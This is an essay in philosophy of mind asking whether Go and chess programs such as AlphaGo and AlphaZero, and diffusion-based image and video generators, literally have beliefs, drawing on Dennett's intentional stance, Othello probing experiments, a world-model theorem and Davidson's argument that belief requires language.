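# Whether Game-Playing and Image- or Video-Generating Neural Networks Have Beliefs

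## What beliefs are and how these networks work

A belief is a state of taking the world to be a certain way, and it is true if the world is that way and false if it isn't. Philosophers disagree about which creatures and machines can have beliefs. Much of the recent argument about machines concerns language models, whose outputs look like assertions. But many neural networks never produce sentences. Some choose moves in Go or chess, and others generate images and video. Whether any of their internal states are beliefs is a separate, open question.

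A network for Go, the board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, might rate a position 0.9 for the player to move, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). Someone might then say the network believes that player will win. If someone asks a video generator for a clip of a person letting go of a ball, and the ball falls in the clip it produces, they might say it believes unsupported balls fall. These descriptions could be literally true, or they could be shorthand, as when people say a car "doesn't want" to start.

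### Belief and its neighbours

In philosophy, "belief" covers far more than creeds and considered opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case, and most beliefs are ordinary ones, such as the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many accounts hold that beliefs share a role in action: someone who believes a claim tends to act as if it were true.

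Belief is one of the mental states that philosophers call propositional attitudes. Each consists of a content, which is a claim about the world that can be true or false, and an attitude towards that content. People can have different attitudes towards the same content. In a game of Go, for example, Black may hope that White's stones in the corner will die, White may fear it, and a spectator may believe it.

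In game-playing systems, desire is the most important attitude to distinguish from belief. Someone who believes that White's stones will die is mistaken if they live, while someone who only wants them to die is disappointed but not mistaken. Beliefs and desires together produce action. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) sketches what a record of a chess system's attitudes might look like. The record lists the goal of winning the game, then a judgement, held with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, then the move. The goals and the judgement are about the same game, but confusing them would badly misdescribe the system.

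The 0.8 in that sketch is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. One standard way to measure credence is by betting. A person who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. Philosophers dispute how credence relates to plain belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with a ticket in a fair lottery whose credence in losing is 0.9999. This person still treats the matter as open and so, on some views, doesn't believe that the ticket will lose. Similarly, even if a network's output probability is a credence, the network may not have a belief.

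Knowledge is usually thought to be a kind of belief, one that is true and well supported. If so, a network with no beliefs has no knowledge of facts about Go. But knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, is hard to see as a set of beliefs, unless cyclists have many beliefs about small adjustments of balance. A strong Go network could therefore be described as having great skill without having any beliefs.

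Someone can suppose or imagine the same thing that they could believe, but supposing and imagining are different attitudes from believing. A player who supposes that White answers in the corner, to work out what would follow, hasn't come to believe that White will. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant. What they imagine is false, which is not a defect in imagining but would be one in a belief. The distinction is an obvious concern for image and video generators, because people ask them to depict dragons as readily as dogs.

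Finally, a thing can carry information without believing anything. A dictionary contains many facts, and tracks in snow show which animals passed in the night. A person can learn about the local wildlife from the tracks, but, as Hofweber and colleagues say, it would be a mistake to credit the snow with that knowledge. So finding information inside a network is not enough to show that the network has beliefs. That would also depend on how the information got there or what the network does with it.

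### Active and stored beliefs

People still believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, or standing, and call it occurrent when the person is consciously thinking it. "Stored" and "active" are simpler terms for the same distinction.

A neural network has two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the strengths of the connections between the network's units. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Activations are the values the units take while the network processes a particular input, so they change with each new game position or picture. Chalmers proposes, as a rough correspondence, that a network would encode active attitudes in its activations and stored ones in its weights. A video generator's weights would then encode a general belief that unsupported things fall, while its activations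 would encode a judgement that a particular ball is now halfway to the floor.

The correspondence is a simplification. Some systems also store information outside the weights and the activations of a single pass, and this stored information is among the more likely places to find a belief about the game in progress.

### How the game players work

AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to none in October 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes its parts. One is a policy network, which takes in the board position and gives a probability for each legal move. The team first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from online games, adjusting its weights to make the moves of human experts more probable. After this training, it predicted the expert's move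 57 per cent of the time. The team then trained a copy further by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with winning as the reward. The improved copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original.

A value network has a similar build but returns a single number. Its target is the average result of a game from position $s$ when the same policy $p$ chooses the moves for both sides:

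$$v^p(s) = \mathbb{E}[z \mid s, \text{ both sides play } p]$$

where $z$ is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the chance of winning is $q$, this average is $q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$, so an output of 0.6 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of a win.

When the team first trained AlphaGo's value network on complete human games, it memorised results, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share a result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, and the two errors became 0.226 and 0.234. The first version was closer to a dictionary of stored results. After the change, the network's evaluations carried over to positions outside its training set, though that alone doesn't make them beliefs.

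During a real game AlphaGo doesn't simply play the policy network's favourite move. It searches, building a tree of possible continuations by running many simulated lines of play. For each move $a$ from each position $s$ in the tree, the program stores an average value $Q$, a count $N$ of how often it has tried the move, and the policy network's probability $P$. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest

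$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

The second term is larger for moves that the policy network rates as probable, and it shrinks as the program tries them more often. When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program evaluates the position there with the value network and by playing the game out quickly to the end with a cruder policy, then combines the two results. It then updates $Q$ and $N$ for every move it followed through the tree. After thousands of these simulations, it plays the move it tried most often.

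A state that might be a belief about who is winning could be in more than one place. The value network evaluates a position in one pass. The search keeps a separate evaluation, $Q$, in ordinary memory outside the networks and revises it over successive simulations. The two evaluations can differ. It also matters whether one asks about a network alone or the whole program. Without any search, the improved policy network still won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

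AlphaZero, the successor that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced, is simpler. One network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ gives both outputs at once, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, and it learns from no human games. It starts with random weights, plays itself using search, and after each game the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce

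$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term measures the gap between the predicted result $v$ and the actual result $z$. The second brings the move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the distribution of moves that the search produced, and the third keeps the weights small. The same design worked for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separately trained network for each. The chess version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, though it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. It could not have been looking up answers in a table, because chess has about $10^{47}$ positions (*Learning to Play*, 2026), more than any table could hold.

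AlphaZero's $v$ is an expected score, which may not be a degree of belief in any single proposition. In Go, as AlphaGo treated it, every game ends in a win or a loss, so the expected score fixes the probability of winning. But chess also has draws, which score 0, so an output of 0 might reflect either a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing.

Go and chess programs can manage without much memory because the whole board is in view. Agents in mazes, box-pushing puzzles and many video games may have to act on things that have gone out of sight or on a plan several moves long. Engineers often give such an agent a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the current view and $h_t$ is the state the network carries forward. This state also stores information, but it doesn't quite fit the split between weights and momentary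 activations. It consists of activations, yet it can last for a whole episode and can hold the location of a door that the agent passed a hundred steps ago.

### How the generators and video encoders work

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a real picture $x_0$ and mix in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

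where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as $t$ grows. The network receives the noisy version and the noise level, and training adjusts its weights to bring its estimate of the noise closer to $\epsilon$. To make a new picture, the program begins with pure noise and applies the network again and again, removing a little of the estimated noise each time. For video, the thing the network cleans up is a stack of frames, often in a compressed form, so that the ball's place in one frame constrains its place in the next. No programmer writes in a rule for gravity. If the ball falls, it falls because that is how the network's estimates came out, after training on many clips in which things fell.

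A few generators work in sequence instead. GWM-1, which Runway released in December 2025, makes video frame by frame and responds to actions such as a camera movement or a robot command. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) calls the system a "world model", meaning one that represents an environment internally and can simulate what will happen there next. Researchers who look inside networks use the term more narrowly, for an internal structure that tracks the state of an environment and how it changes. Good-looking video isn't enough to show whether a product sold as a world model contains such a structure.

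Unlike video generators, many video encoders learn by predicting numerical summaries of video and never produce pictures. Engineers hide part of a clip and pass the visible part through the encoder, a network that turns it into lists of numbers. A second network, the predictor, estimates the numbers that a slowly updated copy of the encoder gives for the hidden part. Predicting these numbers instead of pixels lets the encoder leave out unpredictable detail, such as the exact flicker of leaves. Researchers can measure the prediction error and compare it for possible and impossible events.

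### What "non-language" means

These networks are non-linguistic in the sense that they output moves, evaluations, pictures or lists of numbers rather than statements. The Go network's 0.9 comes closest to a statement, because engineers can read it as a claim about who will win. But the program uses the number as an input to its search, which works whether or not anyone reads it.

Many image generators take a text prompt, which a separate network turns into numbers that steer the removal of noise. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* turns text and image prompts into worlds that a user can explore in real time. Some current systems join a language model to a generator. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* combines the reasoning of the Gemini models with video generation, and Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) announced a version in November that generates and edits 15-second clips. In PAN 2, from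 Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a language model plans actions and a diffusion network with 29 billion weights renders the predicted outcome as up to 20 seconds of video, according to gen-ai.news' *MBZUAI’s IFM Releases PAN 2, an Open 29B World Model* (2026). If such a system has a belief about a falling ball, the belief might belong entirely to the language model, so networks with no language model attached are a better test of whether these networks have beliefs.

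### Probes and interventions

Nobody can tell what a network represents just by looking at its weights, so researchers use indirect methods such as probes and interventions. A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a chosen fact from the network's activations. In an intervention, researchers change those activations to see what happens to the output.

Chalmers explains both with an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on Othello, a board game played with black and white tiles. Their network received only the list of moves so far, never a picture of the board. To test whether it represents a black tile on the square e4, researchers can run it on many games, record the activations at some layer, and note for each game whether there was a black tile on e4. A probe trained on these pairs learns to tell the two kinds of activation pattern apart. If it also works on new games, the activations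 carry information about whether e4 has a black tile.

A probe may pick up a correlation between a network's activations and the board that the network itself doesn't use. An intervention can test whether the network uses it. In one experiment, the intervention took a game with a black tile on e4, shifted the activations to a pattern that the probe reads as a white tile there, and let the rest of the network run. The network's moves then suited a board with a white tile on e4, as one would expect if the altered state stood for the tile. In the stricter sense, a "representation" is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it.

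Both methods have limits. Training a probe requires already knowing the right answers, which is easy for a board game but hard for most other things in the world. Neither method alone shows whether a state is a belief or some other attitude. A state with the content that there is a black tile on e4 could be a belief, a goal or a supposition.

### Conditions for belief

Philosophers have proposed several conditions that a state must meet to literally be a belief, or that a system must meet to literally have beliefs. These conditions come from rival theories, and few people would insist on all of them. For instance, dispositionalists identify belief with a pattern of actual and potential behaviour, so they treat internal structure as incidental.

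1. The system's behaviour is complex, but an observer can predict it well by assuming that it acts rationally on certain beliefs and desires.
2. The content can be put into words. This might mean by the system itself, by an observer, or in some notation that no one speaks.
3. Inside the system there is a representation with that content.
4. The state can be in error, so that there is a difference between its being false and its being about something else.
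5. Truth is its standard of correctness: if it is false, it is defective for that reason alone.
6. It guides action, in combination with something like a desire or a goal.
7. It takes part in inference, and it changes in the light of evidence.

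## Attributing beliefs to explain behaviour

Under the first condition, predictable rational behaviour, an observer can attribute beliefs to a machine without looking inside it. *Intentional Systems*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), is the classic statement of this approach and uses a chess computer as its main example.

### Three ways to predict a move

Someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move from any of three "stances". From the physical stance, they would use only the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the effects of the input through every component to its printed reply. That would work in principle, but a computer has far too many components for anyone to do it. In practice, people take the physical stance towards computers when something has gone wrong, for instance to predict that a flooded one won't start.

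Someone taking the design stance predicts what a program will do from what the program and its parts are for, assuming that each part does its job. Someone who had the chess program could work out its reply to a move by following its instructions by hand. The prediction fails if a part malfunctions, but the predictor doesn't need to know what the parts are made of.

Someone taking the intentional stance predicts a chess computer's move by asking which move would be most rational, given the machine's goals, the rules of chess and the information the machine has. (Philosophers use "intentional" to mean "about something", not "on purpose".) Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope of beating one was to treat it like an intelligent human player. The method is risky because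 it assumes that the machine is well designed as well as working, and because it depends on guesses about what information the machine has.

The step from "information" and "goals" to "beliefs" and "desires" is small, but the machine must be able to use the information. Dennett gives the example of a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. The sheikh possesses its information only in a sense too weak to explain anything the sheikh does, whereas a chess computer's information about the board helps explain its moves.

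Dennett considers it misplaced to doubt whether the computer really believes anything. Someone who predicts a move from the computer's "beliefs" and someone who predicts it from the computer's "information store" do the same calculation and get the same answer. Whether to take the intentional stance is a practical matter. The same person can take it when playing against the machine, the design stance when improving the program, and the physical stance when repairing the machine. Dennett's argument is convincing about prediction, but people also use the word "belief" to distinguish states that can enter into reasoning from mere habits, and that distinction might matter even where the predictions agree.

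### A worked prediction in Go

Suppose AlphaGo is playing Black, and a large White group has one "eye", an empty point that the group surrounds. Black can never capture the group if it gets two separate eyes. White can make a second eye by playing at one particular point, and Black can prevent this only by playing there first. It is Black's turn, and Black will lose the game unless it can capture the group.

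Someone taking the intentional stance can predict in a few seconds that AlphaGo will play at that point, on the grounds that it wants to win and has the information that the group's life depends on that point. To make the same prediction from the design stance, they would have to work through the whole search by hand, which amounts to running AlphaGo. From the physical stance, they would have to follow the electric charge through its chips.

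Now suppose Black is already thirty points ahead in the rest of the game, so that it wins whether or not the corner group lives. An observer who thinks AlphaGo wants to capture as much as possible will still predict the killing move. An observer who thinks it wants only to win should expect any move that keeps the lead safe. The second desire fits AlphaGo's training better, since every win scored +1 whatever the margin. The two observers attribute the same beliefs but make different predictions because they attribute different desires. A single move is therefore never evidence of a belief on its own. Dennett makes the same point about a man standing under a tree. Unless the man wants to stay dry, his standing there doesn't suggest that he believes it is raining.

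Most Go positions are less clear than this one. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, says that in chess the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety per cent of the legal moves. In a Go position with 250 legal moves, the same proportion would leave 25. The better the program plays, the harder it is for a weaker player to work out its best move. An amateur can still confidently predict that AlphaGo will win, but can do so while attributing to it almost no particular beliefs about the board. So the intentional stance can work very well for a strong Go program without supporting many specific claims about what it believes.

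### The queen that comes out early

A chess example from Dennett has become a standard test of whether useful attributions are enough for belief. The designer of a chess program says of a rival program, "it thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark is useful because an opponent can expect to chase that queen around the board, but no internal state of the rival program has anything like the content "I should get my queen out early". Dennett used the example against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that believing something means having a sentence with that content in an internal "language of thought" and using it in the right way.

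Fodor replied by distinguishing a program's rules from the data they operate on. Every computer must have some rules that are built in rather than stated in internal sentences. So Fodor's theory requires an internal sentence only where a thought plays a causal part in the system's reasoning, not for every regularity in its behaviour. The chess program has data about where the pieces are, but nothing in the example suggests that a thought about early queen moves plays such a part.

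Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, looks at how a chess program might come to bring its queen out early. The program could construct the explicit goal of moving its queen, a case Cummins sets aside as boring. In a more interesting version, the program considers its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move with the others. Its scoring method favours aggressive moves, which suits the middle of the game, but few early moves are aggressive enough to score well, so the program reaches the queen too soon. In another version, the program follows poor tactics for controlling the centre. Good opponents exploit these tactics by forcing it to bring out the queen to protect its knights, so early queen moves are the opponent's goal, if they are anyone's.

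In Cummins's view, even a program with the written instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" would not believe it. The programmer believed it, and the program only executes it, much as a rubber band "executes" the rule of stretching when someone pulls it. By contrast, the program can use its record of the current position as a premise in choosing a move, and if the program learns, it can check such records against evidence. Cummins takes both to be necessary for belief.

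There is also a reason to side with Cummins that doesn't depend on any definition of belief. The versions behave differently in new circumstances. If the queen comes out because good opponents draw it out, it should stay at home against a weak opponent, but if the scoring method is the cause, it should come out against almost anyone. An observer relying on "It thinks it should get its queen out early" would predict the same behaviour from both versions. Dennett could answer that the attribution was only approximate and that an observer can refine it. But refining it requires knowing how the program works, which means taking the design stance. Dennett accepts that predictors turn to that stance when a system proves less than rational.

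Nobody wrote instructions about openings into AlphaZero. Its habits come from weights adjusted in training, and the same weights produce its evaluation of the position. So it is less obvious than in Cummins's examples what counts as a rule and what counts as data, and deciding would take evidence about the network's inner states.

### Thermostats and real patterns

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if people do it conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what they know about its state. Even someone who has a machine's whole program may be unable to observe its current state, and a simulation of the machine and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly to help.

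McCarthy was willing to attribute beliefs even to a thermostat, which could believe that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. Talking this way has some use. The instructions for one electric blanket told owners not to put the control on a radiator, because it would "think" the whole room was hot and leave the bed too cold. Attributing this false belief to the control predicts the fault in terms any owner can understand.

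The philosopher John Searle thought it absurd to claim that a thermostat has beliefs. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls this an all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for computers. The worry behind his mockery is serious, because if a thermostat has beliefs, then belief requires so little that attributing it to AlphaGo tells us very little about AlphaGo.

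Dennett's approach can set a stricter requirement. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) quotes a version of his definition of an intentional system that requires the intentional stance to be the most efficient way to predict the system. A thermostat fails this test because "it turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21" completely describes what it does, and adding beliefs and a desire for comfort only makes the description longer.

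In *Real Patterns*, Dennett made the idea of efficiency more exact. His example is a picture with ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones along each row. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If a few dots are the wrong colour, giving the rule and then listing the exceptions is still much shorter. On this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. As the errors multiply, the list of exceptions grows until using the rule is no shorter than listing every dot, and the pattern no longer counts as real.

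Dennett argues that beliefs are real using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off in steps. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and how many of its neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess. To predict its next move, an observer could calculate the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or could work out the best move and expect the computer to play it. The second method takes far less work, so it must be exploiting some real regularity, even though everything in the grid is visible and no extra ingredient called "belief" appears in it. Dennett concludes that beliefs are real in the way that centres of gravity are, as abstractions that belong to good descriptions of real things.

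AlphaGo meets this standard and a thermostat doesn't, which answers fairly well the objection that the account attributes beliefs too easily. But more than one pattern can be real in the same data. One observer might predict AlphaGo's moves by attributing to it the belief that the corner group is dead, and another by attributing the belief that the centre is worth more than the corner. If both predict well, Dennett allows that there may be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a belief has a definite content.

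### Belief as acting as if something were true

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates a more formal definition of belief from earlier work by Francis Rhys Ward and others. Under this definition, an agent believes a proposition $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that $\phi$ is false. The belief is false if $\phi$ is false.

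One example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and chooses to defend or retreat. An attacker sees the choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for escaping attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. Suppose the attacker attacks only signallers who retreat. A weak signaller then gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends. Since strong signallers also defend, an attacker who sees a defence and holds back is right nine times in ten.

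When the signaller is weak, the attacker holds back, as it would if it had observed strength, but it would have attacked if it had observed weakness. By the definition, then, it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. But since both types defend, a rational attacker's credence that the signaller is strong is only 0.9. Like someone with a lottery ticket that will very probably lose, the attacker may be acting on good odds while treating the question as open. This still meets the definition of belief, which depends only on the attacker's choice.

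Sahbane and colleagues apply the definition to agents, which they take to be systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. This rules out the thermostat. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. A Go policy network with fixed weights also fails the condition, since it would give the same move probabilities if the rules of capture changed. The whole AlphaGo program partly meets the condition, because its search works out the consequences of moves from the rules, so changing the rules it uses would change some of its choices. If training continued under the new rules, the network would adapt too.

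The harder condition to apply to a Go program is the one about what it would have done if it had observed that $\phi$ was false. If $\phi$ is "there is a black stone on this point", we can remove the stone and see whether the move changes. If it doesn't, the definition implies that the program has no belief about that stone, which is odd but tolerable. The test is less clear if $\phi$ is "the corner group is dead". The program already observes every stone, and the stones determine whether the group can survive. It has no separate way to observe that the group is alive, and changing the stones to make it alive might change the best move for other reasons. The definition suits games with hidden facts, such as the signaller's strength, better than it suits the judgements that make a Go program good.

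### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. If such an agent is sufficiently general, anyone who can give it goals and observe its choices can recover a world model from those choices alone. A "world model" here is an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the current state and an action.

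The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities stay fixed, there are at least two actions, and the agent observes everything. The agent receives a goal as part of its input. A goal may require it to reach some state now, next or eventually, to do several such things in order, or to complete one of several such sequences. For every goal with up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the recovered estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

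$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.7$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, for instance, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The agent must push it ten times, and its first action commits it to one of two outcomes: the door opens at most $r$ times, or more than $r$ times. The observer offers this choice for each $r$ from 0 to 10. With $r = 6$, "at most six" has a 35 per cent chance, so the best agent chooses "more than six". With $r = 7$, "at most seven" has a 62 per cent chance, so it switches. The observer can infer from the switch at seven out of ten that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time. A less reliable agent may switch a little early or late, which is why $\delta$ appears in the bound.

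Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee no longer held, but the method still recovered the probabilities with low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and that see only part of their surroundings. It also shows that a smaller range of goals is enough.

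AlphaGo and AlphaZero don't meet the theorem's assumptions. They take only the position as input and were trained for a single objective, so nobody can give them a goal such as "lose the corner, then capture the centre". Chess also breaks the requirement that every state be reachable from every other, since pawns never move backwards. Richens and colleagues prove separately that agents whose goals concern only the next state need not have learned a world model. A Go program has one distant goal, so neither result covers it. The theorem would be more relevant to a program that could accept many different goals on the same board.

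Even where the theorem applies, it does not show that the agent has beliefs. Richens and colleagues say it shows that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no further claim about what the agent knows. Older results that derive beliefs from choices can fit some set of beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random. The new theorem avoids this weakness because it recovers facts about the real environment. A variant of the theorem comes closer to showing belief. It recovers the agent's own model, which may be wrong about the world, but it assumes from the start that the agent has such a model and does well by its standard.

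### Predicting a video generator

A video generator has no evident goal. Suppose someone wants to predict the clip it will produce for a prompt about a person letting go of a ball. They might credit it with a desire to show what would really happen and a belief that unsupported balls fall, or with a desire to make clips like those in its training data and a belief that such clips show balls falling. They will predict a falling ball either way, even though the first belief is about balls and the second is about videos.

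A prompt for a cartoon would not decide between the two explanations. If the character runs off a cliff and hangs in the air for a moment, that fits a desire to imitate clips, but someone who favours the belief about balls can add a desire to follow cartoon conventions whenever the prompt asks for a cartoon. In Go, the rules define winning, which limits the desires an observer can reasonably attribute. For living things, Dennett relies on the needs of survival to set that limit. A generator has only its training objective, which is to estimate noise accurately.

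An observer can use that objective to predict that the generator will produce clips resembling its training clips, adjusted to the prompt. This prediction from the design stance is easy to make. It may not let the observer work out exactly where the ball will bounce, but attributing to the generator the belief that balls fall wouldn't either. The intentional stance therefore doesn't save much work here, and the case for attributing beliefs on Dennett's grounds is much weaker than it is for AlphaGo.

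Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, takes a similar view of a language model on its own, before anyone builds it into a chatbot. Such a model only returns probabilities for the next piece of text. Shanahan finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive, because people originally used the word to make sense of creatures that act and find things out. A diffusion model that only removes noise is equally passive. Less caution is needed as engineers build a model into systems that do more, so the argument would apply less to a robot that used generated video to choose its movements.

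Calling a generator a "world model" can hide this difference. A generator that takes an action and produces the next frame, as GWM-1 does, may come close to being a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, since it estimates what follows from an action. But it has no policy and pursues no goals. The theorem derives a model from an agent's success, but it does not show that a system with a model is an agent with beliefs.

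### The lookup table

A machine that looked up its moves in a table listing AlphaGo's reply to every possible sequence of Go moves would play exactly as AlphaGo does. Predictions from the intentional stance would succeed equally for both, so if predictable rational behaviour is enough for belief, the machine has whatever beliefs AlphaGo has. Many people find this impossible to accept, because the machine only finds an entry and outputs it.

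Stich uses Dennett's own example to show how firmly Dennett is committed to ignoring differences in internal processing. A robot called Ruth has internal processes that closely match those of a woman called Mary. Another robot, Sally, gives the same outputs for the same inputs but computes them by a very different strategy. All three have the same beliefs from the intentional stance. Sally may differ from Mary in her delays and errors, but that counts against her only as a model of Mary's psychology.

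One reply is that no such table could exist, because Go has far too many possible games to list. That is a good reason to expect more than a table inside a real Go program, but it doesn't explain why the imaginary table would lack beliefs. Anyone who thinks the table would lack them must already think that inner workings matter. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't distinguish the table from other systems, because it covers every policy that performs well enough, whatever produces it. A table that listed good choices for enough goals would therefore also contain a recoverable world model.

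The test from *Real Patterns* doesn't exclude the table either, if the data are its moves. The table makes the same moves as AlphaGo, so "it plays good Go" compresses both sets of moves equally. Dennett could accept this, since he has argued that a system can follow a wise rule without representing it, much as a bird's wings embody principles of aerodynamics. But an observer could also apply the test to internal activity. During a game AlphaGo's search revises its evaluations over thousands of simulations, and the observer could summarise many of these changes by saying that the program came to rate a move less highly after finding a strong reply. The table goes from the position to the move in one step, so it has no such changes to summarise. Someone who wants to deny that the table has beliefs can therefore keep Dennett's test, but then behaviour alone no longer settles which systems have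 beliefs.

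## Whether belief requires language

If behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a system has beliefs, language is an obvious thing to ask for next. Adults can usually say what they believe, and a Go program can't say anything. But the requirement that a belief be expressible could mean at least three things:

- The believer can express it.
- An observer can state it in a that-clause, as in "the program believes that the corner group is dead".
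- Some notation can express it, even if nobody speaks or reads that notation.

A state can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. The Othello network described earlier can't tell anyone that there is a black tile on e4, but an observer can easily state that content. Conversely, someone who speaks a language nobody else has learned can express beliefs that no observer can report. Chalmers recalls a thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis in which an interpreter has to work out what a man called Karl believes from only the physical facts about him. Lewis wanted Karl's beliefs expressed in both Karl's language and the interpreter's, but nothing guarantees that both languages can express them.

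For board games, expressibility in some notation is a very weak requirement. A claim about a chess position divides all possible positions into those where it is true and those where it is false. Because there are finitely many positions, a list of those where the claim is true would state it exactly, though the list would usually be far too long to write out or read. Writing down the network's activations, by contrast, would record the state itself, as a brain scan might, without specifying how that state represents the board.

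### Davidson's argument that only speakers have beliefs

The idea that animals can't think because they can't talk goes back at least to Descartes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, Descartes was apparently talking about active, or occurrent, thoughts. Norman Malcolm, a twentieth-century philosopher who read Descartes this way, gave an example where it seems natural to credit an animal with a belief. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple, but the dog doesn't see this. It stops at the oak, paws the trunk and barks up into the branches. Most people would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

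The philosopher Donald Davidson was not persuaded that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. In *Rational Animals*, he points out that the oak might also be the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed last time. In a person, believing that the cat went up the oak would be different from believing that it went up the oldest tree, because someone could hold one belief and reject the other, but nothing the dog does seems to show which it has. Davidson also doubts that a creature can think about trees at all without many general beliefs about them, such as that they grow and need water.

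These doubts are mostly about how to report the dog's belief. Davidson's main argument, which he also gave in *Thought and Talk* (1975), is supposed to show that there is no belief to report:

1. A creature with any propositional attitudes has some beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has language.

According to one argument, a creature without language has no propositional attitudes. Few people would object to the first premise, that having any propositional attitude requires having beliefs, since even hoping that the cat will come down seems to involve believing something about where it is.

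Davidson defends the second premise by considering surprise. A man who believes there is a coin in his pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty, while a man with no belief about his pocket would not be. Davidson takes surprise to involve noticing a contrast between what one believed and what turned out to be true, and noticing this requires a belief about a belief. For the third premise he relies on what he calls triangulation. Two people respond to the same object and to each other's responses, and by talking about it they come to see it as something that exists independently of how either of them sees it. Without this, Davidson thinks, a creature would have no idea of the difference between being right and seeming right.

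If having the concept of belief means understanding that other people can have false beliefs, the second premise looks wrong. In the standard test, a child watches someone put a toy in one place and leave the room, sees the toy moved, and then has to say where the person will look for it. On the traditional view, children usually fail until they are about four, but two-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be strange to deny that they believe it. Some psychologists think that infants pass versions of the test that measure where the infants look. If they're right, the third premise fails instead, because these infants can't yet talk.

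Davidson probably meant something less demanding, a grasp that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. But there is evidence of this grasp without language too. In experiments that Karen Wynn reported in 1992, five-month-old infants saw one toy go behind a screen and then another. When the screen came down, they looked longer at one toy than at two. Davidson could answer that the infants were merely startled, which takes no belief about a belief. This seems a fair answer, since even a thermostat registers a mismatch between the temperature and its setting.

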